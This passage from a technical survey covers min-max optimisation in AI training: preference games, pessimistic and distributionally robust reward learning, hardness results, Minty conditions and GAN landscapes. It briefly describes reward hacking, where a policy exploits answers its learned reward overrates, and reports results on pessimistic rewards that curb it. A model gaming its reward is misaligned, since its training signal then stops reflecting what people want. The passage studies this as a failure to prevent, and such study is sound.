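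Tiapkin and colleagues tested preferences that no Bradley–Terry model can fit, using synthetic games. With a neural policy, Nash Prox came closest to the equilibrium, and EGPO's trial step was not enough to stabilise training. With a 4-billion-parameter language model, they compared Nash Prox only with online versions of DPO and IPO, because they estimated that Nash-MD and EGPO would take around 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. Online DPO beat online IPO 52.8% of the time, even though DPO assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and IPO targets the preference equilibrium.

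Win rates against a few opponents are also weak evidence of how close a language model is to equilibrium, because the best possible opponent may be much stronger than any of those tested.

### Pessimistic reward learning

A policy trained on a learned reward tends to find answers that the reward model overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. Pessimistic reward learning adds a critic, which picks the reward that makes the policy look worst while still fitting people's comparisons. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, propose a version called PET, which has no KL penalty:

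min over r of max over π of V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref) + λL(r).

V_r(π) is the policy's average reward, L is the prediction loss on the comparisons, and λ sets how closely the reward must fit them.

This objective is linear in the policy. If the reward is linear in its parameters, r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y) for fixed features φ, then V_r is linear in w and L is a logistic loss, which is convex. The game over all policies is then convex-concave. If the comparisons also vary every feature, L is strictly convex and the equilibrium reward is unique, though the policy may not be.

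Take one prompt and three answers, A, B and C, with a single feature, such as length, equal to 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, so its mean feature is 1. People compare answers that differ by one unit and prefer the longer one 70% of the time. With λ = 1 and m as the policy's mean feature, the objective is

w(m − 1) + L(w).

At w = 0, L has slope −0.2, so the critic cannot gain by changing w if m = 1.2. All answers also earn the same reward at w = 0, so the policy cannot gain by changing. Every policy with m = 1.2 is therefore part of an equilibrium. One such policy gives B 80% of the time and C 20%, and another gives A 40% and C 60%.

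The equilibrium reward doesn't identify these policies. Always answering A is also a best response to w = 0, but a critic that can choose any w between −1 and 1 can then lower the objective from 0.69 to −0.39. A developer who first learns the pessimistic reward and then trains a new policy on it, as PET does, could in principle end up with such a policy.

A KL penalty on the policy solves both problems. Each reward then has only one best response, so every equilibrium has the same policy, by the swapping argument used for linear classifiers. With a penalty of strength 0.1, the example's only equilibrium policy assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.242, 0.324 and 0.434. This policy is also the only best response to the equilibrium reward, so training on that reward recovers it.

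PET avoids a difficult inner maximisation by restricting the policy to best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a base model and returns the one with the highest reward. For any reward r, using r itself to pick the answer is optimal among best-of-n policies, so only the minimisation over r remains. For linear rewards this problem is convex, because the inner term is a maximum of linear functions. But mixing two best-of-n policies does not generally give another, so the set of policies is not convex, and the minimax theorem does not guarantee that the learned reward is the worst case for the policy it produces.

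PET's theorem is about performance, not uniqueness. It assumes that the true reward is in the model class and that rewards lie between −R and R. With high probability, the resulting policy is then almost as good as any best-of-n policy that the data cover well. The bound on the shortfall shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, but it contains the factor (1 + e^R)², which is about 22,000 for R = 5.

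Xu, Kang and colleagues tested PET on summarisation with 1-billion-parameter models. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's summaries to human ones, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets. All four policies were trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Reward | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
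| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward led to severe reward hacking and the pessimistic one did not. This is good evidence that pessimism can replace the penalty as a protection against it. However, the best pessimistic policy was only 0.6 percentage points ahead of ordinary RLHF with a penalty. In direct comparisons, it beat six baselines 50.1% to 72.0% of the time. The results do not show that pessimism can also make the policy unique, which is the penalty's other role.

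### Distributionally robust training

In distributionally robust training, the opponent chooses the data. For reward learning, *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* uses the objective

min over r of max over D of E_D[−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))],

where y⁺ is the answer that people preferred to y⁻. D can be any reweighting of the training distribution within total variation distance ρ, which means that the opponent can move at most a share ρ of the probability. With ten equally weighted comparisons and ρ = 0.2, it removes the two with the lowest loss and gives their weight to the one with the highest loss, which then counts three times as much as before.

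The expected loss is linear in D. If the reward is linear in its parameters, the loss is convex in them, so the game is convex-concave. Gradient descent then comes within ε of the lowest worst-case loss in about 1/ε² steps, each using a batch of about 1/ε² comparisons. This guarantee applies to the average of the parameters over the run.

A large ρ can make the solution useless. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B in 80% of comparisons. Ordinary reward learning sets A's reward log 4 ≈ 1.39 above B's. With ρ = 0.2, the opponent can reduce A's share to 60%, and the gap falls to log 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Once ρ reaches 0.3, the opponent can make the comparisons even, and both answers get the same reward.

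DPO has a similar structure but replaces the reward gap in the loss with

β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))].

A log-linear policy has probabilities proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)) for fixed features ψ. The normalising constants cancel in the gap, leaving it linear in θ apart from a constant, so the loss is convex and the same type of guarantee applies. In the example with β = 0.1, ordinary DPO multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by 4¹⁰, or about a million. The factor is about 58 at ρ = 0.2 and 1 for ρ ≥ 0.3.

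The DPO solution may not be unique even when the loss is convex, because β only scales the log-odds and does not penalise the policy as a whole. If the policy has a separate parameter for each answer and the data never include a third answer C, the loss does not determine C's probability. If people always prefer A to B, there is no finite minimiser unless the parameters are bounded.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by assuming that the data cover the features well enough to make the loss strongly convex. The opponent chooses a data distribution from a ball defined by KL divergence or by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. For log-linear policies, the paper proves that the estimated parameters themselves converge, with an error of order n^(−1/4) for n comparisons.

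*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* also makes policy optimisation robust to changes in the mix of prompts. If the policy can set its response probabilities independently for each prompt, this gives no improvement over ordinary RLHF, because the usual solution π* is already optimal on each prompt and therefore for every mix. The robust problem can have other solutions too, since a policy may do less well on prompts to which the worst-case distribution gives zero probability. The robust objective can improve the policy only if prompts share parameters and the policy has to trade off performance on some prompts against others.

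The convergence theorem for this step assumes log-linear policies and a worst-case distribution that gives every prompt in the batch a minimum positive weight. With total variation distance and no ties, the second assumption requires ρ to be smaller than 1/n for a batch of n prompts. In a batch of 64, even ρ = 0.1 would give six prompts zero weight.

### From linear models to neural networks

For nonlinear reward models, the guarantee in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* weakens to convergence to a stationary point, unless the loss also satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Averaging parameters is justified only for a convex loss, so the algorithm keeps the best model from the run. In each batch, a convex solver finds the worst-case weights, and the algorithm then takes a gradient step on the reweighted loss. The policy optimisation experiments use PPO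 instead of the algorithm in the theorem and scale its rewards by the same weights.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues say that their analysis extends to smooth neural policies, but smoothness alone does not make the loss convex, so the extension would need another source of strong convexity. They also call standard alternating-gradient methods unstable at this scale and use tractable approximations to the worst-case loss. They report that these approximations consistently beat ordinary DPO when test preferences differ from training preferences.

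The total variation version gave mixed results on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The training data came from Unified-Feedback, and the other three benchmarks test performance on different data. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| ρ | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH-Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
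| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The reward model improved slightly at ρ = 0.2, mainly on reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4%. At larger ρ it collapsed, as the example with two answers would suggest. Robust DPO held up much better and even improved on data like its training set. The reweighting may help optimisation or generalisation. Worst-case protection does not explain that gain, because ordinary DPO already minimises the average loss on the training distribution. Robust PPO's gains were small and did not grow steadily with ρ. At ρ = 0.1, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 68.1% on HHH-Alignment and from 59.9% to 61.6% on MT-Bench.

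The next table compares the formulations in the settings the theory covers. The first five rows and the row on policy optimisation assume a separate probability for each prompt-answer pair.

| Formulation | Developer's side | Opponent's side | What is unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF with KL penalty | strictly concave in the policy | no opponent | the policy |
| Preference game, no penalty | linear in the policy | linear in the rival policy | the value; the policy only in some games |
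| Preference game with KL penalty | strictly concave in the policy | strictly convex in the rival policy | the policy |
| Pessimistic reward, no penalty | linear in the policy | convex for linear rewards | the reward, if the data vary every feature; often not the policy |
| Pessimistic reward with KL penalty | strictly concave in the policy | convex for linear rewards | the policy |
| Robust reward learning | convex for linear rewards | linear in the data distribution | the worst-case loss; the reward only with enough data coverage |
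| Robust policy optimisation with KL penalty | concave in the policy | linear in the prompt distribution | the policy on prompts that keep some weight in the worst case |
| Robust DPO | convex for log-linear policies | linear in the data distribution | the worst-case loss; the parameters only with enough data coverage |

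## What can be guaranteed when neural networks make the problem non-monotone?

The uniqueness results for robust RLHF apply to policies, or to models that are linear in their parameters. Training a neural network adjusts its weights, and the game is almost never monotone in those weights. This is true for any loss, attack or data set, because a network's hidden units can be swapped without changing its output.

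### Swapping two hidden units

Take a network with one input t and two hidden units:

v₁ tanh(w₁t) + v₂ tanh(w₂t).

Suppose that the weights (w₁, v₁) = (1, 1) and (w₂, v₂) = (3, −1), together with some choice y* by the opponent, solve the variational inequality. Swapping the two units changes the weight vector but not the network's output, tanh(t) − tanh(3t), so the swapped weights and y* are also a solution. If the problem were monotone, its solutions would form a convex set, and the midpoint of these two would be a solution too. At the midpoint, both units have w = 2 and v = 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input. This is a solution only if no small change to the output weights would lower the loss against y*, which would be a coincidence.

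The m units in a layer can be ordered in m! ways without changing the network's output. If the game were monotone and had a solution, averaging that solution's weights over all the orderings would give another solution. All m units are identical in that average, so the layer is equivalent to a single unit with a larger output weight. Every solution of a monotone game is a saddle point, so this one-unit network would have the lowest worst-case loss that any weights can reach. A game that has a solution therefore can't be monotone if the extra units make the model more robust.

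A weight penalty doesn't help, because a penalty large enough to make the game strongly monotone also makes all hidden units in a layer identical. The game then has only one solution, and swapping any two hidden units in the same layer must leave it unchanged.

The duplicate solutions are harmless in themselves because they represent the same model. But without monotonicity, there may also be solutions that represent different models, some solutions may not be saddle points, and the convergence proofs for extragradient no longer apply.

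### How hard is it to find any solution?

A weaker goal is an ε-approximate stationary point, where neither player can gain more than ε, to first order, by a permitted move. Such a point always exists on a closed, bounded and convex set. For ordinary minimisation, projected gradient descent finds one in about 1/ε² steps, even if the loss is not convex. Several results from 2026 show that no comparable method exists for min-max problems in general.

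Most of these results use the complexity class PPAD, which is defined by a search problem on a directed graph with 2ᴺ nodes. Each node has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge, so the graph consists of lines and loops. Two short programs compute the next and the previous node. Given the start of one line, the task is to find the end of a line or another start. An answer must exist because a line in a finite graph must end, but following the line could take 10³⁰ steps when N = 100. PPAD contains every problem that can be translated into this one, including finding Nash equilibria in general two-player games. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in PPAD. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for all of PPAD, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

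Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that finding a stationary point is PPAD-hard when the constraints are coupled, meaning that one player's choice can limit the other's. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler proof. It takes f(x, y) = (x − y)·V(x) and requires x and y to stay close together. Both components of the game operator are then close to V(x), so solving the game solves the variational inequality for V, and V can encode a hard problem. The difficulty comes from the coupled constraint, because games with this f, which is linear in y, are tractable when the players' constraints are separate. The hardness result doesn't cover ordinary robustness training, where the attacker's budget does not depend on the model's weights.

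**Separate constraints.** Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved in February 2026 that the problem stays PPAD-hard when each variable simply ranges over [0, 1]. The obstacle was that in a zero-sum game, if one player gains by copying the other, the other gains by moving away. Their construction therefore allows the copying to fail. It encodes the values in a logic circuit as distances, where a pair (x, y) that is far apart stands for 1 and a pair that is close together stands for 0. At any stationary point, one of two things happens:

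- All the distances agree with the circuit, which solves a PPAD-hard circuit problem.
- Some pair is close together when it should be far apart, and its position solves a PPAD-hard variational inequality hidden in the game.

The result holds even when 1/ε grows only polynomially with the number of variables d. So no algorithm can guarantee a stationary point in time polynomial in d and 1/ε unless all PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time.

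*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption about PPAD for algorithms that use only the values and gradients of f. In the worst case, such an algorithm needs a number of evaluations exponential in d, however much it computes between evaluations. This result covers extragradient and every other gradient method.

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves that min-max optimization is PPAD-hard even for quadratics in which each variable appears in at most three terms. Without constraints, a quadratic's stationary points can be found easily by solving a system of linear equations, so the hard part must be working out which variables sit at their limits. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) independently proves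 a similar result and leaves open whether a fixed, coarse accuracy is also hard to reach.

**Self-play.** A game is symmetric if f(x, y) = −f(y, x), as in preference games between two policies. If both players start at the same point and follow the same update rule, they always stay equal, so they can converge only to a symmetric solution. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding such a solution is PPAD-complete, even when f is quadratic. This result does not apply to the KL-regularised preference game over policies, where the game is monotone, but it may apply over network weights.

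*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) shows that high accuracy is hard to reach even when each player controls a single number. The paper proves hardness for CLS, a class inside PPAD that also contains the problem of finding stationary points in ordinary minimisation. Any deterministic algorithm that sees only values and gradients needs on the order of 1/√ε evaluations to reach accuracy ε, so two more decimal digits of accuracy require ten times as many. Minimising over one variable takes far fewer, because bisection gains a binary digit with each evaluation. The two-variable result matters only at high accuracy, since a grid search over the square needs only polynomially many evaluations in 1/ε.

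### What worst-case hardness leaves open

PPAD-hardness rules out an algorithm that is fast on every game in a family, but a particular game in that family may still be easy. For example, the quadratics on [0, 1] include x²/2 + xy − y²/2, which is strongly monotone and easy to solve. The hard games are also very artificial. With the constants in Bernasconi and Castiglioni's proof, the construction makes at least 2⁶⁴ copies of each variable, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. A more careful proof could presumably use fewer copies. Nobody has shown that adversarial training or red-teaming produces games of this kind.

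Finding a global minimum of a smooth non-convex function is also intractable in the worst case, yet in ordinary deep learning, gradient descent routinely reaches a low training loss.

However, a stationary point can be easy to find without being robust, as in the matching game, so a claim of robustness needs further evidence.

Developers can also avoid the hard case by making only the opponent's side concave. If f is non-convex in x but concave in y, and the constraints on x and y are separate, known algorithms find an approximate stationary point in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. The perturbation penalty of Sinha and colleagues makes f concave in y when γ > L. Distributionally robust reward learning is also concave in y, because the loss is linear in the opponent's data distribution. In both cases the model can be a neural network.

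### The Minty condition

The Minty condition requires a permitted point z* such that

F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ 0 for every permitted z.

The players' direction of motion, −F(z), never points away from z*. The convergence proof for extragradient requires only this condition, and the one-weight adversarial game satisfies it.

A point z* = (x*, y*) with this property is a saddle point. Setting y = y* in the inequality gives ∇ₓf(x, y*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0, so f(x, y*) never decreases as x moves away from x* in a straight line. Hence x* is a best response to y*. Setting x = x* shows in the same way that y* is a best response to x*.

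The Minty condition is too strong for most networks. Anagnostides and colleagues note in their paper on variational inequalities that the points z* that satisfy the condition form a convex set. Swapping hidden units turns one such point into another, so by convexity, averaging over all orderings of the units gives a saddle point in which the units in each layer are identical. The Minty condition therefore fails, as monotonicity does, when units that differ make the network more robust.

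For problems that do satisfy it, Anagnostides and colleagues give the first algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d and in log(1/ε). Extragradient's running time is polynomial in 1/ε, so each extra digit of accuracy multiplies the work, whereas here it only adds to it. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains every Minty point and repeats these steps:

1. Test whether the centre a of the ellipsoid is an ε-approximate solution, and stop if it is.
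2. Otherwise, take a trial step from a to ã, which is the projection of a − F(a)/(2L) onto the permitted set.
3. Use F(ã) to draw a plane through a. All the Minty points lie on one side of it, at least a fixed distance away.
4. Replace the ellipsoid with a smaller one that contains the half on that side.

The trial step plays the same role as in extragradient. It ensures that the ellipsoid always contains a small ball, so the ellipsoid's volume can't shrink forever and the algorithm must stop. Without the trial step, the plane might pass through the Minty points, and the ellipsoid could become arbitrarily thin before its centre reached a solution.

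The algorithm returns a solution of the variational inequality, which may not be a Minty point. For example, if a single player's loss has slope x(x − 1)², its minimum is at x = 0, which is a Minty point because x²(x − 1)² is never negative. But the slope is also zero at x = 1, where the loss is 1/12 higher, and the algorithm could stop there. Finding the Minty point can require on the order of 1/ε evaluations with one variable, and a number exponential in d with d variables. So even when a Minty point exists, fast convergence doesn't guarantee a saddle point.

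Checking the Minty condition in advance is also intractable, since Anagnostides and colleagues prove that deciding whether it holds is coNP-complete. If the condition fails, there is a short proof that it does, but if it holds, there is probably no short proof in general. A developer can still run a modified version of the algorithm without knowing whether the condition holds, because it returns either an approximate solution or a proof that the condition fails. The proof is a probability distribution over points z for which the average of F(z)·(z − z*) is negative for every candidate z*. This rules out the Minty condition, under which some z* would make F(z)·(z − z*) at least 0 for every z.

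None of this is practical for large networks. The ellipsoid needs a matrix with d² entries, and the prescribed number of steps also grows at least as fast as d². A network with a million weights would need more than 10¹² steps, each updating 10¹² numbers.

### A solution that both players want to leave

The weak Minty condition lets the players' direction point away from z* by a limited amount. Without constraints, it requires

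F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ −ρ|F(z)|² for every z,

where ρ > 0 measures the tolerance. (Some papers write ρ/2 in place of ρ. The limits below all use the form given here.) The following game shows what the relaxation costs:

f(x, y) = −(a/2)x² + xy + (a/2)y², with a > 0.

The operator F(z) = (y − ax, −x − ay), where z = (x, y), is zero only at (0, 0). Since F(z)·z = −a|z|², the Minty condition fails for every a > 0. The weak Minty condition holds with ρ = a/(1 + a²), because |F(z)|² = (1 + a²)|z|². The Lipschitz constant is L = √(1 + a²), so ρL = a/√(1 + a²).

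Extragradient with step 0.5 multiplies the squared distance to (0, 0) by

(0.75 + a/2 + a²/4)² + (0.5 + a/2)².

| a | ρL | Distance multiplied per step by | Distance after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.901 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.973 | 0.064 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 1.128 | about 180,000 |

The method switches from convergence to divergence at a ≈ 0.136. For a = 0.1, it converges to (0, 0), which is not a saddle point. When y = 0, the minimiser's loss is −(a/2)x², which is highest at x = 0, and when x = 0, the maximiser's payoff is (a/2)y², which is lowest at y = 0. Each player is therefore at its worst possible choice against the other. If both variables are limited to [−1, 1], the duality gap at (0, 0) is a. In a training log, both gradients and the loss would settle at zero, although an opponent could still raise the loss to a/2.

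If the players continuously improve their own objectives by moving along −F, they spiral away from this point. Extragradient also spirals away if its steps are too small. With a = 0.1, a step size of 0.1 increases the distance from the point by about 0.5% per iteration. The method converges only if the trial step is long enough to turn the spiral inward. This reverses the usual advice to reduce the step size when training is unstable.

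### How much non-monotonicity can an algorithm tolerate?

The method can still solve the case a = 0.3 with a different ratio of update step to trial step. Let the trial step be 1/L and the update step γ/L. *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* (2022) restates the result that, on quadratics of this kind, the method converges exactly when ρ < (1 − γ)/(2L). For a = 0.3 this means γ < 0.425, and with γ = 0.2 each step multiplies the distance to the solution by 0.94. As γ shrinks, the upper limit on ρ approaches 1/(2L). At a = 1/√3, where ρ equals 1/(2L), the method fails for every γ, though an optimistic variant converged quickly in the paper's experiment.

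Choudhury proves that a version of extragradient that needs only one new gradient per step converges when ρ < 1/(2L), and notes that this limit cannot be raised for this method in the worst case. *Revisiting Inexact Fixed-Point Iterations for Min-Max Problems* (Alacaoglu, Kim and Wright, 2024) extends the range to ρ < 1/L by approximately solving a proximal subproblem at each step. Researchers have conjectured that no gradient-based method can raise the limit above 1/L.

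Other guarantees require a much smaller ρ. *Revisiting Extragradient-Type Methods* (2024) proves a convergence rate for the last iterate, not just the best point seen during the run, but requires ρL ≤ 1/(16(1 + √2)), or about 0.026. *Extragradient Method for (L₀, L₁)-Lipschitz Root-finding Problems* (2025) proves convergence when F has no global Lipschitz constant and its Jacobian can be as large as L₀ + L₁|F(z)|, but the largest permitted ρ shrinks by a factor of 1 + L₁D exp(L₁D), where D is the distance between the starting point and the solution. That factor is 3.7 when L₁D = 1 and about 740 when L₁D = 5, so the guarantee is useful only when the starting point is near the solution. The ellipsoid algorithm also extends to a constrained version of the condition, but only for ρ ≤ 1/(72R²L), where R is the radius of a ball that contains the permitted set.

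A larger range of ρ makes convergence more likely but does not improve the quality of the solution. In the quadratic game, ρL is below 1 for every a, so the wider range covers the whole family, including a = 2, the game on which Alomar and Chavdarova saw extragradient diverge. It also covers a = 100, where a better algorithm would reliably reach (0, 0) even though a player there could gain 50 by moving one unit.

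Hidden units can also make the weak condition fail. Suppose the game has a solution z′ other than z*, and the Jacobian of F is invertible there. At a small distance s from z′, |F(z)|² is of order s², while F(z)·(z − z*) is of order s and is negative on one side of z′. The inequality therefore fails close to z′, however large ρ is. Swapping two hidden units that differ at a solution gives a second solution of the same kind, so the weak condition can hold only if the Jacobian is singular at both. Networks with far more weights than training examples have singular Jacobians, because many changes to their weights leave the outputs on the training data unchanged.

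### Convexity hidden behind the weights

A network's loss usually depends on its weights only through its outputs, and it is often a much simpler function of the outputs than of the weights. A game has hidden convexity if it is convex in the minimiser's outputs and concave in the maximiser's, even if it is not convex-concave in the weights. For example, (sigmoid(θ) − 0.9)² is convex in the output sigmoid(θ) but not in the weight θ. Swapping hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs, so it does not prevent the solution from being unique in terms of outputs.

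*Exploiting Hidden Structures in Non-Convex Games for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2023) uses this structure to correct the gradient. If a player has one weight and one output, a plain gradient step moves the output in proportion to the hidden game's gradient times the squared slope of the output with respect to the weight. Dividing the step by the squared slope cancels this distortion, so the output moves as if the player controlled it directly. With many weights, a matrix replaces the squared slope. If the hidden game is strongly monotone, the method converges linearly with exact gradients and at a rate of 1/t with noisy ones. In a test on rock-paper-scissors with two small networks as players, it reached the equilibrium of playing each move a third of the time.

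The proof assumes that, whatever the weights are, a small change to them can move the outputs in any desired direction. Ordinary networks break this assumption. If all the weights of the tanh network are zero, every derivative of its output with respect to them is zero, so that point is stationary for any loss.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that training can avoid such points if the networks are wide enough. Each player trains a two-layer network with random Gaussian initial weights, and the players take turns making gradient steps. The loss is

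I₁(outputs of the minimiser) + I₂(outputs of both) − I₃(outputs of the maximiser),

where I₁ and I₃ are strongly convex and I₂ is bilinear. The proof has three steps:

1. Let σ be the smallest singular value of the Jacobian of a player's outputs with respect to its weights. If σ > 0, the player's squared gradient is at least proportional to μσ² times what the player could gain by a best response, where μ is the curvature in the outputs. When both players satisfy this two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, every stationary point is a saddle point.
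2. With high probability, a wide random network has σ well above zero at the start of training and throughout a ball around its initial weights.
3. Inside this ball, the steps shrink geometrically, so the whole path has a limited length. If the networks are wide enough, the path is shorter than the radius of the ball and never leaves it.

The players then reach an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). Taking turns matters because simultaneous steps can diverge in games with the same structure.

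Every successful run ends with the same outputs on the training inputs, so the solution is unique in that sense. At the end of such a run, σ > 0 and the gradient in the weights is zero, so the gradient in the outputs is also zero. Only one set of outputs satisfies this, because the hidden game is strongly convex-concave. The weights still depend on the random start, so two runs may behave differently on inputs outside the training data.

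The required width is of order μ²n³/d₀, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples and d₀ is the input dimension. Comparable results for ordinary minimisation require a width of only about n. Ignoring constants, logarithms and μ, 1,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels each would require about 1.3 million hidden units. The 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, with 3,072 input values each, would require about 40 billion units and more than 10¹⁴ weights.

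### How close is this to robustness training?

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis see the architecture as the main gap between their theorem and practice. Practical networks have many layers of moderate width, and developers usually run several attack steps for each step on the model. The theorem also excludes ReLU activations because they are not smooth, and it assumes that a saddle point exists, which is in doubt for deterministic deep classifiers.

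The form of the loss is an even bigger obstacle for adversarial training. The theorem requires each player to have its own network, with the two networks' outputs interacting only through a bilinear term. An attacker who perturbs an image changes the input to the defender's network, so the perturbation and the weights interact inside that network. Even for the one-weight logistic classifier, the loss is convex in the perturbation, whereas the theorem requires it to be concave in the maximiser's outputs, and using wider networks would not change this.

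Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also study games in which the players choose inputs to two fixed random networks. They prove that alternating steps reach an ε-approximate equilibrium in about (1/ε)log(1/ε) steps. This setting is closer to an attack search, but the result does not cover training because the weights never change.

The KL-regularised preference game is a better match because the win rate is bilinear in the policies and the penalties are strongly convex in them, as the theorem requires. But a language model outputs logits, and the win rate is not bilinear in the logits, nor is the KL penalty convex in them. Treating the probabilities as the outputs restores the right form, but then the network includes the conversion from logits to probabilities and is no longer of the two-layer type. The KL penalty also violates the smoothness assumption, because its gradient grows without limit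 as the probability of an answer approaches zero.

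## What do training runs show about monotonicity?

A training run can show that a game is not monotone, since a single violation is enough, but no sample of points can confirm that it is. Most training reports rely on loss curves and success rates, which cannot establish either.

### Measurements that can rule monotonicity out

Cycling proves nothing by itself. The game xy is monotone, and descent-ascent spirals away from its solution. Convergence proves nothing either, as this game shows:

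f(x, y) = −x²/4 + xy − y²/2, with F(x, y) = (−x/2 + y, −x + y).

With η = 0.5, descent-ascent converges to (0, 0), and the distance to that point shrinks by about 6% per step on average. Yet the game is not monotone, because f is concave in x. When y = 0, the minimiser's loss is −x²/4, which is highest at x = 0.

| Observation | Possible in a monotone game? |
|---|---|
| The losses cycle or the run diverges | yes |
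| The run converges | yes |
| The product (F(z) − F(z′))·(z − z′) is negative for two checkpoints | no |
| The symmetric part of the Jacobian has a negative eigenvalue | no |
| Two runs reach exact solutions, and a point between them is not a solution | no |

The product between two checkpoints needs only both players' gradients at each checkpoint. It is linear in F, so gradients from a random sample of the data give an unbiased estimate, though an estimate from a small sample may have the wrong sign. A positive value does not prove monotonicity, because another pair of points may violate it. In the matching game (x − y)², the product is 2(Δx² − Δy²), where Δx and Δy are the distances the two players have moved. It is negative only if the maximiser has moved farther than the minimiser, so the violation would not show up in many pairs of checkpoints.

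For a neural network, one checkpoint is enough, because swapping two hidden units in a layer supplies a second point. Let a and b be the weights attached to the two units, and let g and h be the gradients of the loss with respect to them. The swap exchanges a with b and g with h, so the product between the two points is

2(g − h)·(a − b).

This is also the rate at which gradient descent, in very small steps, reduces the squared distance |a − b|². If training pushes the two units apart, the product is negative and the game is not monotone. Hidden units usually start with small random weights and grow apart as they specialise, so most runs should fail this test early.

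The Jacobian of a network with a million weights has 10¹² entries, but software can multiply it by a vector without storing it, and repeated multiplication finds the eigenvalues of largest magnitude. The test for monotonicity uses the eigenvalues of the Jacobian's symmetric part, not those of the Jacobian. In the example above, the Jacobian's eigenvalues are about 0.25 ± 0.66i, and their positive real parts explain why the run converges. But the symmetric part has eigenvalues −0.5 and 1, and the negative one rules out monotonicity.

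**Different end points** are evidence against monotonicity only if both are solutions of the same game. The product between them is then zero, which is consistent with monotonicity, so we check the midpoint m instead. Since F is zero at both ends, the products between m and each end are equal and opposite, and one of them is negative unless F(m) is perpendicular to the line joining the ends. Real runs stop short of an exact solution, so when two of them end in different places, one or both may be unfinished.

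When the checkpoints are network weights, all these tests apply to the game over weights. The KL-regularised preference game is still strongly monotone over policies even if the game over weights fails every test.

### What happened in GANs

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, made measurements of this kind on GANs to find out whether the rotation seen in toy games such as xy also occurs in realistic training, and whether training ends at a local equilibrium, where neither player can gain by a small change. They trained the original "non-saturating" GAN and WGAN-GP on the MNIST digits, the CIFAR10 photographs and samples from a mixture of two bell curves.

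One test for rotation used a straight line through the space of weights from the random starting point to the best checkpoint. It measured the cosine of the angle between the line and F at points along the line and slightly past its end. If F only attracts the players to the solution, the cosine switches sign there. If F only rotates them around it, the cosine is near zero except for a bump close to the solution. A bump appeared in every case, usually along with a sign switch. The Jacobian also had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts, which also indicate rotation.

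Rotation is no evidence against monotonicity, because the Jacobian of xy has the purely imaginary eigenvalues i and −i. The stronger evidence comes from the curvature of each player's own loss with the other player held fixed. Berard and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of largest magnitude, 100 of them for the mixture and 20 for the image data. The generator had negative eigenvalues at the end of training in every set-up, so it was never at a minimum of its own loss. (Such a point is often called a saddle point of the loss, which is different from a saddle point of the game.)

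A single negative eigenvalue of the generator's Hessian H_x rules out monotonicity, even when the game is not zero-sum. Monotonicity requires d·Jd ≥ 0 for every direction d. If d moves only the generator, along a direction v of negative curvature, the terms coupling it to the discriminator vanish and d·Jd = v·H_x v < 0.

The generators nevertheless produced good images, with inception scores of 7.33 and 7.65 on CIFAR10. Most of the end points were also stable under joint training, since the computed eigenvalues of the Jacobian had positive real parts. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle, which would roll off if the saddle stood still but stays near the centre if the saddle rotates fast enough.

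Such a point may be optimal for a player who commits first. In the game −x²/4 + xy − y²/2, the opponent's best response to x is y = x, which gives a worst-case loss of x²/4. The min-max choice is therefore x = 0, although x = 0 maximises the loss against a fixed y = 0. This cannot explain every GAN in the study, because with the non-saturating loss on CIFAR10, the discriminator also had directions of negative curvature and so was not at a best response.

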